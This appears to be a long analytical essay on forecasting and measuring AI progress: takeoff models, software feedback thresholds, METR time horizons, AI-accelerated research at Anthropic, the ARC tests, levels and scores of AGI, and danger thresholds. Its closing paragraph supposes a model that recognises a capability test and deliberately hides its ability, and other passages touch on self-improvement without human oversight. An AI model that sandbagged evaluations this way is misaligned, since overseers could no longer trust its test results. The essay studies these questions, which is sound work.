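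The definition is also demanding because it requires AI to do *all* of the work. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, called this the weakest part of his own case. If AI could do only 99% of the work, people would still have to do the rest, and progress might go no faster than they did.

AI research is much narrower than science as a whole. Most of it happens on computers, so machines might take it over while people still run biology laboratories. If so, step 2 of the argument for catastrophe could begin with a system that falls well short of most definitions of AGI.

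### Takeoff models and the superhuman coder

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) models AI that improves continuously through better algorithms and more computing power for training, and gradually takes over the work of improving both. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. People had called this kind of takeoff "slow" because it has no sudden jump, but three years is a short time for such a large change, and Davidson thought the name was wrong.

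*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, divided the automation of AI research into milestones. The first was the "superhuman coder", a system that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, only faster, and is cheap enough for the company to run many copies. Later milestones covered the rest of research, including choosing which experiments to run. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

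The group has since changed its milestones and its dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used the "Automated Coder" as a milestone, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, all the group's forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

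These definitions replace a list of abilities with a choice that a company could face. But they compare AI alone with people alone, while companies use both. Suppose human researchers make one unit of progress a month without AI, AI makes two without people, and together they make five. The company has passed the milestone, yet dismissing its researchers would cut its progress by 60%. A Superhuman AI Researcher in this sense might arrive well before people stop being useful.

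### The feedback threshold

A company could automate all of its research and still not have an intelligence explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Researchers usually study whether one would happen by holding hardware fixed and looking only at software quality, which is how much AI work a company can get out of the same computers.

Let $r$ be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If $r$ is 2, total research has to grow only 1.41 times for software quality to double. If $r$ is 0.5, it has to grow fourfold. In general, each doubling of quality takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the doubling before. But if AI does all the research, better software also means more or faster researchers on the same computers, so the work proceeds twice as fast. The time needed for each doubling is therefore the time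 for the previous one multiplied by

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

This is less than 1 if $r$ is greater than 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few take this long:

| Doubling of software quality | Months if $r = 0.5$ | Months if $r = 1$ | Months if $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |
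| All five | 372 | 60 | 34 |

When $r$ is below the threshold of 1, software takes 31 years to double five times. Above it, five doublings take less than three years, and in the model infinitely many would occur within 41 months, as in the growth equation with an exponent above 1. Real software has some best possible version, so $r$ would eventually have to fall. How much software improves before then matters as much as whether $r$ starts above 1.

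### Computing power for experiments

The table is based on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. But testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which can occupy many chips for days. If a company gained a million brilliant AI researchers but no additional chips, it might have to leave most of their ideas untested for a long time.

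One simple way to model this is

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or artificial, and $C$ is computing power for research. The exponents come from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, as described in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of somebody else's post. With $C$ fixed, ten times the labour gives only about 3.5 times the progress. Each doubling of software quality now speeds up research by 46% instead of 100%, which raises the threshold for $r$ from 1 to about 1.8. If $r$ is 1.5, there is an explosion in the first model and a gradual slowdown in this one.

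Better software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, because a more efficient method can train an equally good model on fewer chips. If that requirement fell as fast as software improved, the threshold would go back to 1. How much this helps depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large training runs.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that many algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ calculations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. Some past progress attributed to better software may therefore have come from larger training runs, and that progress would not continue if hardware stayed fixed. Davidson agrees that this counts against an explosion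 but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish data that would test this.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's "time horizon" is the measure that forecasters of automated research have used most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve of roughly this form:

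$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

$P(t)$ is the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which $P$ is one half. If $h$ were 40 hours and $b$ were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

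In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026. METR released an update on 20 November 2026, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

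Timing people on long tasks is expensive. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the others. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update helps by adding much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

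Increasing task length by the same factor also does not always require the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time could therefore stay steady even if the real pace of progress changed.

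As METR points out, the tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google for the length of real tasks that AI completes there 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

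METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a serious weakness in systems meant to automate AI research, since researchers have to choose what to work on.

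It's also unclear how long a time horizon AI needs before it can replace engineers. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is partly why his forecast became earlier. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. That speedup is more relevant to self-improvement, because a time horizon doesn't show whether AI's work makes the next model arrive sooner.

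### AI doing research at Anthropic

METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to estimate how much AI was speeding up research there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

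If 80% of a doubling is due to AI, AI alone multiplies the pace by $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used that figure to conclude that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later about 75%. These findings are compatible because benchmark results can be behind schedule while AI's contribution to research is ahead of it.

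The 80% is the least certain part. The post that Barlark summarises argues that if AI makes ideas easier to produce, a sensible company also buys more computing power to test them, so those chips deserve credit for some of the acceleration. Its calculation attributes only 44% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean a pace 1.36 times as fast instead of 1.7. The calculation assumes that the price of chips doesn't rise as a company buys more, which the post's author admits is probably false.

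METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The investigation is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. But Anthropic could keep adding hardware throughout, so the investigation did not test whether the process would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

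### Algorithms and computing power

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published more evidence about software in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It included the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations to train.

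OpenAI had published its own figures in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress may keep accelerating even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Software can clearly improve a great deal without enormous training runs, and an explosion on fixed hardware would require such improvement.

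But the figure of $10^{26}$ calculations covers only training a model, and excludes the experiments needed to find out how to train it. A company may run thousands of experiments before one successful training run, so it could be severely short of chips for research even if the final run uses relatively little computing power. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Falling loss does not show whether people or machines found the better algorithms, and estimating $r$ would also require knowing how much human and artificial research effort went into each improvement.

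### Erdil, Patel and the remaining disagreement

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) puts Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo's at over 50%, though Erdil said 10–20% in the conversation. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

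Erdil traced most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the software feedback loop. In the loop he described, better AI uses a fixed amount of computing power more and more efficiently, until improvement by many orders of magnitude produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence was too weak to make this likely. Kokotajlo expected companies to automate AI research fully, most likely in 2027, and progress to accelerate a lot afterward. Unlike Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008, Erdil and Kokotajlo could name the same quantity as the source of their disagreement.

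Patel changed his mind between August and November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI went from struggling with school math competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models better, and they can test that.

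This is a good but incomplete reply to the objection that AI lacks judgement. A mathematical proof takes few resources to check, but some ideas about AI can only be evaluated in a large training run. If AI proposes a thousand plausible methods and the company can test only ten, someone has to judge which ten to test.

Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest, because AI could beat every expert by 2030 while the limits of robotics, regulations and cautious employers delayed full automation for another decade. They disagree more clearly about Erdil's 20% figure, since someone who accepted it would be unlikely to expect AI to beat experts in every field as early as Patel does.

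The median Metaculus forecast of 28.1 months between weak AGI and superintelligence starts from a system that need not be able to do any AI research, so it only seems to measure the same thing. The interval can also shrink without anyone expecting a faster takeoff. If forecasters expect superintelligence in January 2030 whatever happens, each month that passes before somebody runs the Atari test shortens the interval by a month.

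### What "recursive self-improvement" now covers

AI-assisted coding fits a loose definition of recursive self-improvement, because Claude helps engineers build the next Claude, which then helps them more. Compilers and chip-design programs have also helped people build their successors for decades, without causing an intelligence explosion. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in early 2026 that AI made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if all research labour sped up that much, Greenblatt's exponent implies only about 1.3 times as much progress with the same chips.

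Leading companies do not always use the term so loosely. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which treats it as still to come. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) introduces an interview with an OpenAI researcher by asking how people will know that models are aligned "before we kick off RSI". Mowshowitz writes of "full RSI", which implies that a partial kind may already exist.

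Both uses of the term can mislead. If a company announces that recursive self-improvement has begun, but means that AI writes most of its code, listeners may think an intelligence explosion is under way. A promise to avoid only self-improvement with no people involved allows AI to improve at almost any speed, as long as someone approves each training run. Kaplan's oversight condition matters for safety, but it does not measure how strong the feedback is.

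In August 2026, Anthropic published a document saying that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

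## Levels and scores of capability, 2019–2026

Measures of automated research cover only one kind of work. Other researchers have tried to measure how close AI has come to human ability in general, using scores or levels. François Chollet, who had argued against an intelligence explosion in 2017, complained in 2019 that most tests of AI measured the wrong thing.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

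In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. The measure must account for what a system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how much the tasks differed from those it had practised. If two people who have never touched a piano take ten lessons each, the one who plays better afterwards is the more efficient learner. A third person who plays better than both after twenty years of practice is not necessarily a more efficient learner than either.

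Chollet argued that developers can produce skill without intelligence by writing the solution into the program or by adding training data. His hypothetical example was a program with a table that lists a good move for millions of situations in a video game. In a new situation, the program uses the move listed for the most similar one. With enough entries, it could play any game well, but it would have learned nothing that helped with a different game. His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

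Chollet rejected Legg and Hutter's idea of a single scale for all possible agents. He compared general intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus, and human minds are also general only within limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He therefore proposed testing AI on the kinds of tasks people can do, with people as the standard.

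This definition leaves out some dangerous systems. An AI that learned to hack from a billion examples could do as much damage to a familiar kind of network as one that learned from ten. Step 5 of the argument for catastrophe, that the system is capable enough to take control, depends on what the system can do, however it learned. But efficient learning would matter when the system faced new problems, and people trying to stop it would create many of them.

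### The ARC tests

Chollet put his definition into practice with a set of puzzles called ARC. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only some basic knowledge that people seem to be born with about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

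AI systems scored below 20% on the first version of the ARC test for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a harder version in 2025. That year's competition drew 1,455 teams, and the best scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each completed level as

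$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in a human baseline and $a$ is the number the AI used. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. The maximum for a level is 115%.

The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. People had solved every game, but The Decoder warned that the two results were not on the same scale. The baseline is roughly the median for people who finished a level, so about half of those people would score below 100%. A very low score can also mean that an AI solved some levels clumsily. Newer models also scored below 1% at first, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

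Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with a harness that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories.

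ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. With the second harness and the highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. But 99.9% seems the better measure of what Astra can do. Human players kept their reasoning between moves, and a company that deploys a model can let it do the same. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems for a similar reason, though they admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

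### Why a perfect score did not settle the matter

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In 2026, its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* released data from 458 human participants and called the data the "receipt" for ARC Prize's claim that AGI did not yet exist. When Astra closed the gap with human performance later that year, ARC Prize said that this was not proof of AGI.

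This follows from the definition. If an AGI can learn anything a person can, then a system that cannot learn one thing people learn easily is not an AGI. Success at 135 games leaves all other skills untested. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is rarely true outside a game.

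No list of tests can confirm a claim about *any* skill. ARC Prize is now considering tests of recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, and Astra's successors may pass those too. Anyone using the definition to decide when AGI has arrived needs to say beforehand which results would be enough.

ARC Prize made one falsifiable prediction, which turned out to be wrong. It expected AI to need more actions than people even after learning to solve the games, but later reported that Astra needed fewer.

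Astra's score is weaker evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's full sense, because the formula counts a model's actions in the game but not its earlier experience. For a large language model, that experience includes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes should not take it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that tests of this kind may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Astra can clearly learn unfamiliar games quickly, but its score doesn't show how far this ability would carry over to an unfamiliar job.

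### The levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, whose grid separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of things it can do, divided performance into levels:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
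| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system must meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to reach that level, and one that reached level 5 would be a superintelligence. The ChatGPT of 2023 was competent at short essays and simple programming, but it counted only as an "Emerging AGI" because it was much worse at mathematics and at getting facts right.

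The levels make some old disagreements easier to state. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that chatbots were already AGIs fits level 1. Many earlier definitions fit level 2, and Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. People who disagreed about whether AGI existed could agree that a chatbot had reached level 1 but not level 2. The levels remain useful because the executives who declared AGI after Astra's release specified no definition or test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

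But Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks to include, whether any should be compulsory, and what share of them a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. The share chosen could greatly affect a system's rating. A system at the 95th percentile on 80 tasks out of 100 and at the 30th on the rest would be an Expert AGI if the required share were three quarters, but not even a Competent one if it were nine tenths.

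### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues also proposed six levels of autonomy, from no AI at all to an AI agent that acts by itself. At the levels in between, AI can be a tool for small tasks, a consultant that people call on, an equal collaborator, or an expert that leads the work while a person guides it. Better AI makes more autonomy possible, but people decide how much to allow. For example, a company could use the same model to check the spelling in its contracts or to negotiate them.

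Risk therefore depends on both scales. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills or trust it too much. The risks from fully autonomous agents include misalignment and concentration of power. A single overall level also doesn't show the order in which a system acquired its skills. Morris and colleagues think this order could matter, because a system that mastered chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be particularly dangerous.

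In the argument from general intelligence to catastrophe, capability levels are most relevant to step 1, the arrival of AGI. Steps 3 to 5 also require a system that pursues goals and can act on them. A highly capable system that only answers questions, and whose answers people check, has fewer ways to gather resources than a slightly less capable system that controls a bank account.

Morris and colleagues write that their definition of a fully autonomous agent, the top level of their autonomy scale, implies an ability to behave in an aligned way without constant oversight and to consult people when appropriate. Yet they also list misalignment as a risk of that level. If alignment is part of the definition, a misaligned agent running by itself would not count as fully autonomous, even though that is the case people worry about. The scale works better if it measures only how much the system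 does without a person.

"Levels of AGI" also predicted that full autonomy would become practical with systems at level 4 or 5. Companies now let AI agents work for long periods with little supervision, even though there is no agreed test for assigning those agents a level.

### DeepMind's plan and Legg's "minimal AGI"

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) limits its safety plan to level 4 AI, which matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues thought such AI could plausibly exist by 2030. The plan leaves two problems for later: new risks from superintelligence, and "goal drift", in which a system's goals change over time.

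Engineers can use a level in this way to specify what sort of system their safeguards must handle, without anyone having to announce that AGI has arrived. A critic can then ask whether a particular safeguard, such as having people check an AI's work, would still succeed against a system better than 99% of the people checking it.

The limit is reasonable only if developers have time to extend the plan before they build something beyond level 4. Shah and colleagues assume that a small increase in computing power or research effort will not make AI far more capable, so they can test their methods on each generation before moving to the next. But they also think AI might speed up AI research in a runaway loop. In that case, there could still be many generations between level 4 and superintelligence, but only a few months to test them.

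Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and a co-author of both papers, uses a simpler scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, a "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A "full AGI" can do everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

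Minimal AGI requires less skill than Competent AGI, because the system is compared with ordinary people instead of people who have the relevant skill, but it requires more consistency. In Legg's proposed test, a system must first pass a collection of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of how it works then spend months looking for something ordinary that it cannot do. The system qualifies if they find nothing.

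The search makes the claim unusually easy to refute, since one convincing failure is enough. It also makes it hard for a developer to prepare, because there is no known list of questions. People would still argue about what counts as typical. For example, if a system could do everything except recognise which of three voices sounded angriest, they would disagree about whether that was a fatal weakness or an unimportant oddity.

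On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. This forecast can be compatible with a much later one for AGI defined as requiring expert performance. It is also little evidence about step 2 of the argument for catastrophe, since most people cannot do AI research.

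### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty colleagues, specifies the tasks that Morris and colleagues had left unspecified. It takes them from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI under this definition.

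| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total is an ordinary average, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a system has full marks in nine abilities and none for storing memories. Its score is

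$$\frac{9 \times 100\% + 0\%}{10} = 90\%$$

A system with full marks in nine of the ten abilities and zero in retaining new information scores 90%, the same as a system with nine points out of ten in each. The second might be a good colleague, but the first would need the project explained again every day. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain new information could be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example themselves, compare the result to amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

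One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, although GPT-5 was much better, so this average penalizes a zero too heavily.

The weights also affect how far away AGI seems. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities split the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities split the remaining 40% equally, it would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

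Whatever the weights, GPT-5 scores at least as high overall as GPT-4, because it was at least as good at all ten abilities. A system also needs full marks in everything to reach 100%, as long as every ability has some weight. The definition of AGI therefore depends less on the choice of weights than the percentages do. A headline that GPT-5 was "57% of the way to AGI" would mostly reflect that choice, and would not indicate how long the other 43% would take.

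### Human abilities as a template for machines

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how psychologists divide up the mind. An older version of the theory had 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues removed six physical or sensory ones and derived their ten from the rest. The older list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If the new score did the same and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's score would rise to 61% with no change in its performance.

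A more serious problem is that abilities which go together in people may not go together in machines. GPT-4 got full marks for writing clear paragraphs but none on a test of letters, which includes questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". We would assume that a good essayist could answer that. But language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, so they can write well and still be bad at spelling puzzles. A short test can indicate a much wider ability in people because of how human minds work, but it may not do so in machines.

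Chollet had warned in 2019 against using human abilities as a strict template for AI tests, though he thought they could inspire such tests. He wanted to leave out reading and writing because people acquire them through experience. Burnell and colleagues also started from psychology and arrived at ten abilities, but not the same ten. Their list includes attention, social cognition and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and has no separate entry for mathematics. Test designers who start from psychology evidently still have a good deal of choice about which abilities to include.

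Hendrycks and colleagues reply that human cognition is the only example of general intelligence we have. They also want to stop developers from hiding a weakness with a workaround. A model that cannot form lasting memories can appear to remember by keeping a huge amount of text in its context window or searching a database. They consider these workarounds expensive and unreliable for work that depends on weeks of experience.

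That was a fair description of many systems in 2025, but a workaround can become good enough. For someone assessing danger, it does not matter whether an AI stores a stolen password in its network or in a text file. A better test would give the AI several weeks of work and check whether it forgets anything important.

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of averaging by comparing a system with people on each of ten abilities and publishing the whole profile. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at social cognition. They predict that a system with a significant weakness in any of these abilities will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Researchers could test this prediction to find out whether the chosen abilities matter, but good tests are still scarce for several of them, including attention and learning.

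### Thresholds for particular dangers

An AI system can be dangerous without scoring 100% on any measure of capability. *A Definition of AGI* lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic virus, attack power grids, keep itself running indefinitely or do all AI research without people.

Companies' safety frameworks take the same approach. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, sets safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories. Each level names dangerous abilities and the protections they require. Morris and colleagues noted that the leading models of the time were at the second level.

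Shah and colleagues explain how DeepMind applies its framework to misuse. Staff work out how someone could use AI to cause severe harm and which abilities the attacker would need from it. They set a threshold for each ability and build tests to tell when a model is near it. If the model is below the threshold, DeepMind can argue that it is safe because it cannot help an attacker. Otherwise, the company restricts access, monitors users and protects the model from theft, and testers then try to get around these measures.

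Testing models for particular capabilities makes disagreements about danger much more specific. Two people who disagree about general intelligence could both watch a test of whether a model can break into a copy of a hospital's network. They would get the result before the model's release, without having to decide whether it understands what a hospital is.

An argument from inability depends on how hard the testers tried, though. Shah and colleagues point out that an attacker may put in far more effort than they do. Astra's ARC score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the harness. If a company tested a model's hacking ability with the less suitable harness, it could honestly but wrongly report that the model was below a threshold. Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

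Legislators have mostly used definitions that are even easier to apply, since a company can tell whether it is covered without deciding what intelligence is. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. California's SB 53 uses $10^{26}$ to define a frontier model, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above half a billion dollars. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers.

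Compute and revenue thresholds are sensible ways to decide who has to publish a safety framework and report incidents, but they are poor evidence about which systems could cause a catastrophe. On Kaplan's figures, a law that covered only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. A revenue threshold covers a large company whatever its methods, but it could miss a small one with an excellent algorithm.

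### Goals

Levels and scores have made step 1 of the argument for catastrophe much easier to test, as long as people say which level they mean. Capability thresholds do the same for parts of step 5. Neither provides much evidence about step 3, which concerns what a system will try to do.

Two copies of a model could score the same on every test and still pursue opposite goals. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks and how well it shares human values, will strongly affect how safe it is, but they leave these tendencies to other research. ARC Prize counts "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but there the term means working out how to win a game. An AI can be very good at that without having any goals after the game ends.

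Leaving out goals also weakens the measurements. An ability test shows what a system can do only if the system tries. A low score on a hacking test could mean that a model cannot hack, or that it recognised the test and deliberately hid its ability. Someone who already knew the model's goals could tell which was true, but not from the score alone.

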